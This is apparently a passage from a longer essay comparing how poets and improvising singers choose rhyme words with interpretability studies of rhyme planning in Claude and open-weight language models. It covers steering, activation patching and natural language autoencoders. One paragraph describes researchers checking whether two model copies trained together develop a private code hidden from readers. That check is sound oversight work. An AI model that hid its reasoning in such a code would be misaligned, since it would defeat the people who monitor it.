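For *Creative Thought in Poets* (1935), the American psychologist Catharine Patrick showed a landscape picture to 55 poets and 58 people who did not write poetry. She asked each of them to write a poem about it while saying aloud whatever came to mind, and she took down their words in shorthand.

Patrick used the transcripts to test a theory that creative thought has four stages: preparation, incubation, illumination and verification. For a poet, these roughly mean collecting ideas, letting one return and develop, giving it a first form, and revising. Psychologists still study incubation, and Chaudhuri (2025) reports mixed findings on whether demanding or easy activities are better during a break.

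The four stages describe the making of a whole poem, and a poet could choose a rhyme word in any of the last three, so they don't show whether the rhyme word came before the rest of its line. The brain scans of poets have the same limitation. A transcript like Patrick's could be more useful if someone checked, line by line, whether the poet spoke the last word before the others. It would still miss any word the poet thought of but didn't say, and talking aloud may change how people compose.

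Keystroke logging, which records each key a writer presses and when, would not require the writer to talk. No published study seems to have used it to find out when poets choose their rhyme words. A writer who chooses the rhyme word late will often pause just before typing it, while one who already has it should type it without hesitating and may have paused before starting the line. The pause before the last word is better evidence, because people pause before a new line for many reasons, such as deciding what to say.

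### When the poet can change either line

In Mayakovsky's account, the answers to the three questions vary from line to line. He had *trezvost'* before the rest of its line and kept it even when it was hard to rhyme. He deleted the syllables he had reserved for the words before it.

The second line is a mixed case. He had already written "Perhaps you are flying" when he began looking for the rhyme, so he did not choose *vrezyvayas'* before starting the line. But he then changed "perhaps" to "emptiness" to suit the rhyme word, so the finished line reads as if he had planned the rhyme from the beginning.

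Early words that suit the rhyme are weaker evidence of planning on paper than in performance, because a poet who is writing can find the ending last and then add the words that lead up to it. A bertsolari can't change an opening that the audience has already heard.

If nothing suitable rhymes with the end of the first line, poets can also change that ending and try again, as Mayakovsky considered doing with *trezvost'*. Readers may therefore meet the rhyme words in the reverse of the order in which the poet chose them, as in the Cretan couplet about the voters. In the stanza for Esenin, *trezvost'* comes two lines after *vrezyvayas'* and seems chosen to rhyme with it, but Mayakovsky had *trezvost'* from the start and found *vrezyvayas'* last.

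## How Claude chooses a rhyme word before writing the line

A language model can't revise a couplet as a poet can, so if it reaches the end of a line without a suitable rhyme, it has to use an unsuitable one. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues nevertheless set out to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024, did not plan ahead.

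Researchers asked Claude for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", taking the most probable token at each step.

### How researchers trace a word to its causes

Lindsey and colleagues first built a *replacement model*, a version of Claude in which features replace the MLPs. For each prompt, they added a correction wherever the replacement model's results differed from Claude's, and they copied Claude's attention patterns without trying to explain them.

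They then draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features influenced which others. They start from the output, here "rabbit", and calculate how much each feature strengthened or weakened it. They then do the same for those features, working back to the words of the prompt. The full graph is too tangled to read, so they remove the weak links and group features with similar meanings by hand. According to Anthropic's summary, the work takes a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

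The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers test its predictions in Claude itself by changing the strength of the features. They choose the groups and labels before running these tests, so they can't adjust them to fit the results.

### The route from "grab it" to "rabbit"

The graph for "rabbit" did not fit late selection, because an important group of features was active at the newline, before the second line began. The main route has three steps:

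1. Features at the word *it* activate features for rhymes in "eet", "it" or "et".
2. These activate features for particular words, including "rabbit" and "habit", at the newline. Features for words that contain the "ab" sound of *grab* also contribute.
3. At the last token before the rhyme, the "rabbit" features strengthen other features that make Claude output "rabbit".

The planned-word features were active only at the newline. The model can retrieve "rabbit" from there through attention at later tokens, so the features did not have to carry the word from one token to the next. The graph can't show what directs attention to the newline, because the researchers copied the attention patterns without tracing what produced them.

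Lindsey and colleagues drew a second graph for *like*, a word in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features at the newline appeared in this graph too, where they strengthened a group of features that are usually active just before a comparison such as "like a". This is backward planning. A comparison is an easy way to fit the word "rabbit" into a sentence about a man's hunger, and Claude began one several words before writing "rabbit".

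### Changing the planned word

In the first tests, the researchers left the second line unchanged and measured only the probability of its last word. At the newline, they suppressed the features for the planned words and the rhyme sound, or added features for other words and sounds. Both kinds of change strongly affected which word Claude was likely to end on.

The researchers then repeated one intervention at each token in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding "green" with a feature they had found in another poem. The intervention changed the ending only at the newline. If a strong "green" signal simply made Claude more likely to write *green*, it should also have worked at later tokens, closer to the end of the line.

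To find out whether the planned word shapes the whole line, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude rewrite the line after each intervention, producing 500 versions per experiment. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude tended to write a different line that led sensibly to "habit". The middle of the line also changed, from the comparison to wording that suited the new ending. This is stronger evidence than the "green" test because "habit" was already one of Claude's own candidates, and the researchers only had to suppress "rabbit".

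Finally, they added "rabbit" or "green" at the newline in a random sample of 25 poems. Claude ended the line with the added word in 70% of cases, which would be 35 out of 50 if they tried both words in every poem. These are some of the successes they list:

| Subject of the first line | Its last word | Claude's own rhyme | Second line with "rabbit" added | Second line with "green" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
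| Moonlight | *light* | *night* | Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit. | Upon the meadow's verdant green. |
| Rainy weather | *fall* | *all* | Soft and slow like a timid hare. | And all the world is wet and green. |
| A bot | *Claude* | *flawed* | Who loved to chat like a rabbit. | who tried to be helpful and green. |

Claude's second line in the first poem was originally "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, Claude had the moon shine on a meadow so that the line could end in *green*. The word fits less well in the line about the bot, which is called "helpful and green" for no clear reason. None of the new endings rhymes, so the added word evidently overrode the rhyme Claude would otherwise have made. One of the "rabbit" lines ends in *hare*, which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

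### How settled the word is at the newline

Claude had at least two candidate rhymes at the newline, so "chooses" may overstate how settled the word was. "Rabbit" was the stronger candidate, but "habit" was also available, and the words Claude wrote next probably helped determine which one it used. By the time it had written *His hunger was like a starving*, only "rabbit" made sense.

In ordinary use, the software often picks a token other than the most probable one. An unexpected word early in the line could then make a different rhyme word more likely. Lindsey and colleagues' tests show that the features at the newline influence the ending, but not that Claude has ruled out every other ending before it starts the line.

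### What the study could have missed

Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that either Claude doesn't always plan or their replacement model lacks features for some of the words Claude plans. The test on 25 randomly chosen poems slightly favours the second explanation. The added word took effect in most of them, so Claude can apparently use a planned word at the newline even in some poems where the researchers would not have found one. But an added feature might work by a route that Claude doesn't normally use.

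The researchers got satisfying insight from their method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which covered poetry and other subjects. They published the cases that worked, and even in those they explained only a small part of what the model was doing. The carrot couplet therefore shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme before writing the line, but not how often it does.

Outsiders can't rerun the experiments, because both the model and the replacement model are proprietary. Other groups have looked for the same mechanism in open models but haven't always found it. In *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), for example, steering at the newline never redirected the rhyme.

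### Turning an activation into text

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers tried the carrot couplet on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, using a different tool. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way of translating an activation into ordinary English and back. It uses two modified copies of Claude:

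- The *verbalizer* receives a single activation, in place of a word in its prompt, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
- The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.

The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction, the quantity they minimise is

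error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

or the average squared distance between the two. They report the result as a score,

score = 1 − error / variance

where the variance is the error they would get by always guessing the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the two copies could develop a code that only the reconstructor could decode. To discourage this, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on ordinary English summaries, then penalised it for departing too far from what it had learned. They also checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the words'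 ordinary meaning.

### What the description of the newline contains

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of the couplet and had the verbalizer describe the activation at the newline. The description has five short paragraphs, all of which mention a rabbit. It presents the text as a comic verse about an animal and suggests several endings, including "Because he was a greedy rabbit" and "For that is the habit of a rabbit". These endings contain both candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", that Lindsey and colleagues had found in the older model.

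The description also contains mistakes. It gives "rabbit" as the final token, although the line Claude had just read ends in *grab it*, confusing the text so far with what may come next. It also quotes a sentence about a white jacket that appears nowhere in the prompt. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, uses that sentence as an example to warn that such descriptions can be wrong.

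A less obvious problem is that the verbalizer is a copy of Claude and can complete rhymes itself. If the activation contained only the information that a couplet had just mentioned a carrot and ended its first line with *grab it*, the verbalizer might still add *rabbit* to its description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their verbalizer could in principle infer things the activation doesn't contain.

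Another difficulty is that the couplet may have been in Opus 4.6's training data. Anthropic had published it more than a year earlier, and Opus 4.6 completed it with exactly the same second line as Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the couplet was in the training data, the model could have been recalling the ending, and we would learn less about how it finds a rhyme for a new line.

### From rabbit to mouse

To test whether the description captures something Claude uses, the researchers edited it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. Subtracting one result from the other gave a direction, Δ, that represents the edit. They added it to Claude's activation at the newline:

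new h = h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

α sets the size of the change relative to the activation. When α is 0.5, the added part is half as long as the activation.

At that strength and above, Claude stopped ending the line with *rabbit*. It most often ended with *mouse* or *house*, in roughly equal numbers. One version read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the researchers count only about half of the attempts as successful, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

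The experiment shows that a change at the newline can alter how Opus 4.6 ends the line. It is weaker evidence that the model had planned *rabbit* there. As the researchers point out, the edited description contained the word "mouse", so steering may simply have made Claude more likely to write that word. The mouse in the house of a cat looks like an example of this. The clean version is also weak evidence of backward planning, because "His hunger was like a" leads to a mouse as easily as to a rabbit.

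In a stricter test, the researchers replaced the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description, rather than adding a direction to the original. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, it consistently produced *mouse*, provided they used the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planned words.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.6 may use the plan at a different layer or spread it over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may lose part of it. If the plan is spread over several tokens, the finding that only the newline matters would hold for the older model but not the newer one.

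### How far to trust the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured the verbalizer's reliability on ordinary passages, where they could check its claims against the text. It was right more often about general themes than about details such as names and quotations. Its false claims were usually still related to the subject. Claims it repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true than those it made only once.

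These checks cover only claims about text the model has already read. A claim that Claude is about to write *rabbit* concerns the model's own processing, and researchers can compare it only with Claude's later behaviour. In its summary, Anthropic recommends reading the descriptions for themes and confirming them by other methods. For the carrot couplet, the rabbit is clearly a theme, and the steering experiment partly confirms it.

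### A new couplet in Claude Sonnet 4.5

As of early December 2026, the most recent published work on rhyme in a leading commercial model seems to be an experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). Like the other two studies, it comes from Anthropic, and several researchers, including Jack Lindsey, worked on all three, so it is not an independent replication. But it uses a different couplet and a tool that can't invent a rhyme, as a verbalizer might.

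The tool, called the *Jacobian lens*, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. For each layer, the researchers measured how small changes in an activation affect the model's final-layer activations at that token and later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 passages to obtain a matrix, J. To read an activation h, they calculate

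word scores = W · norm(J h)

where *norm* rescales the result and W is the matrix Claude itself uses to turn its final activations into scores for each token. Averaging over many passages separates a general tendency to produce a word from whatever happens in one particular text. The lens can only detect words that are a single token.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night," and it continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the lens already showed *fight*. The researchers then swapped the part of the activation that represented *fight* for the part that represented *light*, leaving the rest unchanged. The word after "Prepared to face the" changed from *coming* to *morning*, and the line ended in *light*.

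Unlike *green* and *mouse* in the earlier experiments, *light* rhymes with the first line, so the swap replaced one plausible plan with another. Claude changed the previous word to fit. This is backward planning, though the changed word is right next to the rhyme and *morning light* is a stock phrase. The researchers made the swap at every token, so the result doesn't show whether Sonnet 4.5 stores its plan at the newline.

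They also tested what happens when Claude loses much of this information. At each token, over a range of layers, they removed the ten words that the lens showed most strongly, except for any that Claude was about to write. In the most severe version, Sonnet 4.5's sonnets scored well below those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. A sonnet requires more than rhyme, so this doesn't show how much of the damage came from losing planned rhymes.

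Gurnee and colleagues also compared three tools for finding words that Claude was preparing but had not yet written. For poetry, they applied each tool at the newline. The Jacobian lens found the expected words considerably more often than the *logit lens*, which treats an intermediate activation as if it were the model's final one. The *tuned lens*, which researchers train to predict the model's output, found almost none. The token after a newline begins the next line, so a tool that looks for the next token can easily miss a rhyme word planned for the end.

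## Tests of rhyme planning in open-weight models

Five studies published between August 2025 and September 2026 looked for rhyme planning in open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. Their conclusions range from no planning in one small model to planning in all 23 models tested. The studies used different models, methods, and standards for what counts as a plan.

### The carrot couplet in a small model

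In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes as well as Claude's ending, "rabbit".

The researchers counted a feature as planning only if it passed two tests. First, it had to favour a particular future word, which they checked by converting the feature directly into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary. Second, subtracting the feature early on had to change the next token and at least one later token before the planned word, and remove the planned word from the output.

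No part of Gemma's computation passed both tests. The features that favoured "habit" affected the output only at the token just before it. Two other groups of features were active, one for sounds such as "et" and one for compulsion, as in "must" and "had to grab". "Habit" fits both the sound and the theme, so the model could select it late, without having represented it earlier.

The evidence comes from a single couplet, and the tests are strict. The first requires a feature to favour one particular word. A feature for the sound "et" therefore fails, and a model that prepared a group of rhyming words early would still count as choosing late. The second test excludes even the "an accountant" example, because the planned word affects only the article before it.

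The same model does pass both tests on other tasks. Nainani and colleagues ran their method on 60 short programming problems that Gemma could solve. They got a clear result on 24, with planning in 13 and late selection in 11. In one problem, the program had to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which is numbered 1 in Python. Gemma already had a feature for that "1" when it wrote a comma several tokens earlier. When the researchers suppressed the feature, Gemma closed the bracket instead, and the program no longer worked. So a model of this size can plan a few tokens ahead, at least in code.

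### Steering 23 models towards a new rhyme

Maar and colleagues wanted a method simple enough to use on many models. They tested 23, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, from Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. Their steering direction from rhyme family A to rhyme family B was

s = 1.5 × (average activation for lines ending in B − average activation for lines ending in A)

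The researchers tried adding the direction at each layer and at either of two tokens, the last word of the first line or the newline after it, and kept the combination that worked best for each model. They then had each model write a second line 50 times for each of 20 first lines they had not used to calculate the direction.

Steering at the last word worked in every model. All but two, which rhymed poorly to begin with, produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. Steering at the newline, where Lindsey and colleagues had found Claude's candidate words, had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

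Jacopin tried to repeat part of this work in *Planning or Improvisation?*, with mixed results. Steering cut the share of correctly rhymed lines from 60% to 30% in Llama 3.2 3B, but could increase it in Gemma 2 2B. He points out that the steering direction is much longer in some models than in others, so multiplying it by 1.5 in every model disturbs some far more. This is a fair objection to comparing models by how well they respond to steering. However, he always steered at a layer about 80% of the way through the model, which may partly explain his weaker results. Maar and colleagues chose the best layer for each model and found that steering at the last word usually worked in earlier layers.

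### Do the earlier words lead to the rhyme?

Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal among language models, even at 1 billion parameters. Their argument depends on the regeneration test, in which the model supplies the last word of its second line without access to the first line. Steering the rhyme isn't enough to show planning, because it would also work on a model that looked back at the first line only when it needed a rhyme.

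For instance, one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with *brick*. The researchers then gave it only "And stood for years, enduring every" and checked whether it still ended the line with a word in *-ick*. To estimate how often this would happen by chance, they counted how often the model produced words from each of the other rhyme families. All 23 models did so more often than chance. When the researchers had steered the original line towards a new rhyme, the shortened line led to the new rhyme about as often as an unsteered line led to its own. Steering had therefore changed the earlier words in a way that suited the new ending.

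Hanna and Ameisen reached a much more negative conclusion about Qwen-3, one of the families in that sample. They had Qwen-3 32B write 985 new first lines on 43 topics, so that the couplets were unlikely to be in the smaller models' training data, and asked five models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for the second line. The largest rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, or 80% if vowel-only rhymes such as *craze* and *page* count.

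They steered with features instead of averages. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for the original rhyme sound by −3 and added features for another sound at 7 times their usual strength. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed more than random variation in sampling would explain.

But the new words didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach. The researchers removed the last word from an original second line and from a steered one, then had the model finish both while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model found that rhyme about equally often with either line.

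The two tests may disagree because only one of them hides the first line. In Maar and colleagues' version, only the second line can suggest a rhyme, so even slight preparation can raise the result above chance. In Hanna and Ameisen's version, the first line is still in the model's input and the steering is still on, and together these could easily outweigh a slight contribution from the wording. Both results would make sense if these models prepare for their rhymes a little, but not enough to help much.

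Shared subject matter could also explain part of the positive result, since an average over *-ight* lines may reflect a theme of light and darkness as well as the sound. Theme is unlikely to explain all of it, because in Gemma3 27B the steered and unsteered results were close for each rhyme family, including those such as *-ip* that have no obvious theme.

### How the rhyme reaches the end of the line

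Hanna and Ameisen also traced how the Qwen-3 models find their rhymes, using up to 100 successful couplets per model. In one couplet, the 14-billion-parameter model follows "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model shows little sign of planning when it starts the second line, but about halfway through, features that usually respond near the end of a line of verse become active. They direct attention back to the end of the first line, which brings the sound of *stayed* into the second line. Features for that sound then stay active until the model writes *laid*.

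The researchers tested this account by changing the near-end features. When they strengthened these features at the start of a line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens early. Some then kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed the features, the same models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had all rhymed correctly before.

In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found a similar mechanism that depends heavily on two *attention heads*, the units that carry out attention within a layer. They steered the model at the newline and recorded the two heads' outputs, then turned the steering off and inserted only those outputs. In four couplets, this recovered 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the model's choice of the next word.

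In the couplet about the brick house, Gemma2 9B normally favours "every trick" after "And stood for years, enduring", but with steering towards *-ain* it favours "sun and rain". The heads attend to the last word of the first line and the newline throughout the second line, but they usually affect the output only near the end of that line. This is backward planning over a few words, since "sun and" prepares for "rain". It starts later than in Claude's carrot couplet, where the planned "rabbit" affected a comparison in the middle of the line. Four couplets from one model can't show how common this is, and the researchers looked specifically at places where steering had a large effect.

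### The last word against the newline

The location matters because any model would represent the sound of the first line's last word at that word, whereas finding information about the rhyme at the newline suggests that the model has prepared something before starting the next line. Ma and Rui used activation patching to compare the two locations in 14 Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

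The test used five pairs of first lines. The lines in each pair were identical except for the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in *fear*. The model was also given the opening of the second line, in this case "and hoped that". In a successful patch, the model read *fright* but received the activation for *fear*, and it finished with "someone would appear". The two last words in each pair have similar meanings, so the patch changes the sound much more than the subject.

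The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when the researchers patched all layers at once. Each figure comes from 100 lines:

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

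Patching one layer at a time showed how Gemma-3 27B differs. Up to about layer 30, a patch at the last word changes the rhyme. After that its effect drops sharply, while the effect at the newline rises to a peak of 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui call this a handoff, and they traced most of it to five attention heads that copy information from the last word to the newline. The 63% is rough because it comes from only five pairs of lines, with results ranging from 40% to 90%. But the same handoff appeared when they tested steering on many more lines.

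Their probes had also found rhyme information at the newline in Qwen3 32B and Llama-3 70B, where patching had almost no effect. *Before the Choice* (November 2026), a paper on how to interpret such signals, describes three reasons a probe may succeed, which could explain the mismatch. The model may have computed a future option, the activation may store general relations from which the option follows, or the probe may have learned to reconstruct the answer. In a couplet, a probe might predict *night* from an activation that contained only the sound of *fright* and the subject of the line.

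### What steering at the newline changes in small models

Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* concentrates on the newline in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He had three of them write the last line of a four-line poem while he steered at the newline just before it. In one experiment on Gemma 2 2B, he steered with a feature for the word *around*. If the newline held the plan for the rhyme, the line should have ended in *around* or a word that rhymes with it.

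Instead, the steering made *around* the first word of the line in 703 of 720 attempts. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends with the required rhyme. The steering had a strong effect on the next token but did not change the rhyme six words later.

A simple count of line endings would have hidden this, because the number of lines that ended with the new rhyme sound rose from 21 to 38 out of 720 with steering. But some of these lines began with *around* and then repeated it or ended in *found*. When he excluded every line that contained *around*, the count fell from 17 without steering to zero with it. He chose this stricter count after seeing the results, but the other two models in this test produced almost no lines to count by any method.

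He had selected features that make a model write a given word, but a plan might use other features. He therefore also patched the newline in Gemma 2 2B, a test that requires no features. He took two poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line and inserted the newline activation from one into the other, at every layer. The fourth line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases with the patch and 4 of 1,260 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

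The model rhymed correctly in only about 28% of its lines even without the patch, so a perfect transfer would have moved perhaps 350 of the 1,260 rhymes. Eleven is still very few. The newline activations in the two poems did differ, so the newline contained some information about how the third line had ended, but the model didn't use it for the rhyme.

Jacopin says he did not recover Claude's mechanism in these models, but does not claim to have refuted it. He is also more cautious here than in his earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, which presented rhyme planning in small models as an early decision that the model never corrects. That paper also reported that a different attention head dominated for each rhyme group. But its steering worked only immediately before the rhyme word, which Jacopin now accepts is compatible with late selection. He also corrects a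 technical mistake that had made three inactive rhyme features appear active in the earlier paper.

### A plan, or a sound to look back to?

Both newline results for small models come from experiments that left the last word of the first line unchanged. A model that doesn't use the newline could still rhyme by attending to that word, as most of the models in the patching study seem to do. Whether rhyming this way counts as planning is still an open question.

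Hanna and Ameisen count it as forward planning, because something the model computed at the end of the first line causes the later rhyme. That fits their definition, but it is a weak sense of "planning". Changing the activation at the last word is often much the same as changing the word. In four of the five successful examples that Ma and Rui print, they made the patch in one of the first three layers, when the model has barely begun to process the line. A rhyming dictionary also gives different rhymes for *fear* and *fright* without planning them.

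The Qwen-3 circuit supports this simpler interpretation. Information about the rhyme sound stays at the end of the first line until the second line is well under way, and the model retrieves it when it has to produce a rhyme. This is similar to a person writing most of a line, then glancing up the page to check what it has to rhyme with.

Gemma-3 27B is harder to explain this way. By the later layers, changing the last word no longer affects the rhyme, so the model must already have moved the information elsewhere. Ma and Rui admit that the newline might influence the rhyme only when someone replaces its activation. This is less likely because the last word stops affecting the rhyme at the same time. Maar and colleagues found that the same model could still rhyme well when they blocked attention to either the last word or the newline, but not when they blocked both. The second line led most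 reliably to its rhyme when the model could attend to both.

Even so, the five heads in Gemma-3 27B might only copy the sound of *fright* to the newline before the line begins. That would be a form of preparation, but it wouldn't amount to choosing a word.

The most useful evidence would show whether the early part of the second line depends on the rhyme. Researchers could test this by blocking attention to the first line's last word and the newline during the first half of the second line only. This would not affect a model that retrieves the rhyme sound late in the line, because the block would have ended by then. A model that plans from the start should write an opening that leads less reliably to the rhyme, and the regeneration test could measure the difference. Using pairs such as *fright* and *fear* would keep the subject nearly constant. None of the five studies limited the block to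 part of the line.

### Planning a word or planning a rhyme family

Claude's newline contained features for "rabbit" and "habit", but most of the evidence from open models concerns only the rhyme family. To test single words, Maar and colleagues gave two Gemma models the line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight" and steered at the newline towards either *night* or *light*. This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, less than they achieved with whole rhyme families. They suggest that planning for a specific word may develop only in larger models.

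The researchers calculated each word direction from only a few lines, compared with 85 for a rhyme family, so the word directions may have been less accurate. But they also found that capable models need very few examples for rhyme-family steering, so the small number of lines is a less convincing explanation for the weak result in Gemma3 27B.

One feature in Gemma2 9B, which responds to words that rhyme with *night*, may show how the model represents a planned rhyme family. It is also active at the newline after the first line of a couplet ending in *-ight*, but not after the second line, when the rhyme is complete. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the words but not to the newline. This fits the steering results, in which the newline affects the rhyme in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B.

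In Qwen-3, the features often represent only part of a rhyme. One may represent the vowel in "stayed" and another its final consonant. But in a minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for specific words. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night".

The researchers tested whether such features could make a model prepare for a word by strengthening them while the models continued short fragments of children's stories. One story normally went "She saw a cat and started to follow it", but became "She saw a cat in the night" with the "night" feature strengthened. Strengthening a "dream" feature sometimes produced "had a recurring dream". Even in the largest model, only about 10% of the continuations contained the word, made sense and had changed the wording to suit it. The preparation usually covered a short phrase rather than a whole line.

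Language models do represent specific words reliably over shorter distances. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (September 2026) tested whether a probe could predict the word after *a* or *an* before the model had written the article. The probe's five most likely words agreed with the model's own about 90% of the time at best. The researchers kept only examples in which the model's top predictions for the article and the next word were both correct, so the figure for ordinary text is probably lower. The task is also much easier than rhyming, because the planned word comes immediately after the article and the sentence often makes it obvious.

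### Why size is not the whole explanation

In these studies, larger models generally rhyme more often, carry more information about the coming rhyme at the newline, and are more likely to adapt a phrase to a planned word. Hanna and Ameisen found that forward planning improves before backward planning does. As one would expect from these findings, the clearest negative results come from models with fewer than 3 billion parameters.

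Size can't explain which models use the newline. Gemma2 9B uses it, but the larger Gemma-3 12B does not. Gemma-3 27B also uses it, while Llama-3 70B, which is more than twice as large, shows no sign of doing so. Something about how Google designed or trained some of its models seems to matter, but nobody has identified what.

Differences in tokenization probably don't explain the gap between model families. The Qwen and Llama tokenizers treat a comma followed by a line break as one token, while Gemma's splits it into two, so Ma and Rui were not patching quite the same thing in each family. But the first lines that Maar and colleagues print have no comma before the line break, and steering at the newline still had little effect in Qwen and Llama.

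Later training may also make a difference. Companies usually start with a *base model*, which only predicts text, and then train it further to follow instructions. Maar and colleagues found that the instruction-trained versions rhymed better and showed more planning. Jacopin's four models were all base models, so their lack of instruction training, as well as their size, may have hurt their results. In the programming tests, Gemma's base version also did worse, solving only 7 of the 13 problems on which the instruction-trained version planned. Nainani and colleagues still found planning in the base version, and think the extra training mostly helps a model choose between plans.

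Hanna and Ameisen suggest why ordinary text prediction might not teach a model to prepare for its rhymes. The model always predicts the next word from a human writer's text. If it fails to predict "an" before "accountant", the correct article appears anyway, and the model can still predict "accountant". It never has to finish a line that its own earlier words have spoiled. Reinforcement learning might encourage planning, because the model would have to continue from its own output. None of the five studies tested this idea by following one model through training.

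No study of open models published since September 2026 seems to have tested rhyme planning directly. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (October 2026) counted the rhymes in poems by several open models. Among rhymes no more than two lines apart, it found 20,077 different pairs of rhyming words in the poems by Gemma 3 27B and 9,817 in those by Qwen3 4B. A model can have a large stock of rhymes and still choose each one late, though it may be significant that Gemma 3 27B, which uses the newline, also has such a wide range. The model that used the most individual rhyme words, OLMo 3.1 32B, was not in any of the five planning studies.

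Jacopin thinks the next step is to find the smallest open model in which the whole Claude result holds, including features for particular words at the newline. Gemma-3 27B is the obvious place to start, because researchers have already shown that its newline affects the rhyme. They have not yet found a feature there for a word like "rabbit", or suppressed one and shown that the model then writes a different line.

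## Whether people and models use the same strategy

Aitor Mendiluze had settled on *ordea* as his last word before he sang about a friend who offers pills, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had "rabbit" and "habit" available as endings before it wrote about a man who grabs a carrot. In both cases, the words that followed led up to the ending. The table compares these two cases with the others. *Working memory* is the small amount of information a person can keep in mind while doing something else, and "not known" means nobody seems to have reported or measured the point.

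| Case | What comes first, and when | Candidates | How the writer keeps it | How it changes | Do earlier words suit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yugoslav epic singers | A stock phrase, when its half-line comes up | Usually one for each idea and space | Long-term memory | The singer tries another phrase if a new word doesn't fit | Over a word or so, perhaps inside a phrase he already knew |
| Cretan couplet singers | The second line, both rhyme words or the first rhyme word | Not known | Working memory | Not known | Yes, sometimes the whole first line |
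| Mallorcan and Basque singers | The closing point and its rhyme, before the first line | A few wordings, then one | Working memory, for most of a minute | The singer forgets it or thinks of a better one | Yes |
| MC Kajo | The argument line, before the line that leads into it | Sometimes several retorts | Working memory, for a line or more | Not known | Yes, in the priming line |
| Mayakovsky | A rhythm, then most of the rhyme words | A long series for the hardest rhyme | Memory and paper | He rejects a word and looks for another | Yes, partly through revision |
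| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Particular words, at the newline before line two | At least two | Stored activations | Not known, except when researchers intervene | Yes, from the middle of the line |
| Gemma-3 27B | At least the rhyme sound, at the same newline | Not known | Stored activations | Not known, except when researchers intervene | To some extent |
| Qwen-3 14B | The rhyme sound, which the model retrieves about halfway through line two | Usually a rhyme family | Stored activations at the end of line one | Not known, except when researchers intervene | Little, and mostly in short phrases |
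| Open models under 3 billion parameters | Probably the rhyme sound, late in line two | Not known | Probably stored activations at the end of line one | Not known, except when researchers intervene | Slightly or not at all, depending on the test |

### Keeping an ending in mind

A singer has to remember the ending while attending to the tune, the audience and the current line, and sometimes forgets it. This can't happen in a model, because its activations at the newline stay available until the line is finished, though most open models apparently don't use them.

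Attention can also be far more selective than a person's memory. In Gemma-3 27B, Ma and Rui found three attention heads at the newline that each put about 95% or more of their attention on one token, the last word of the first line.

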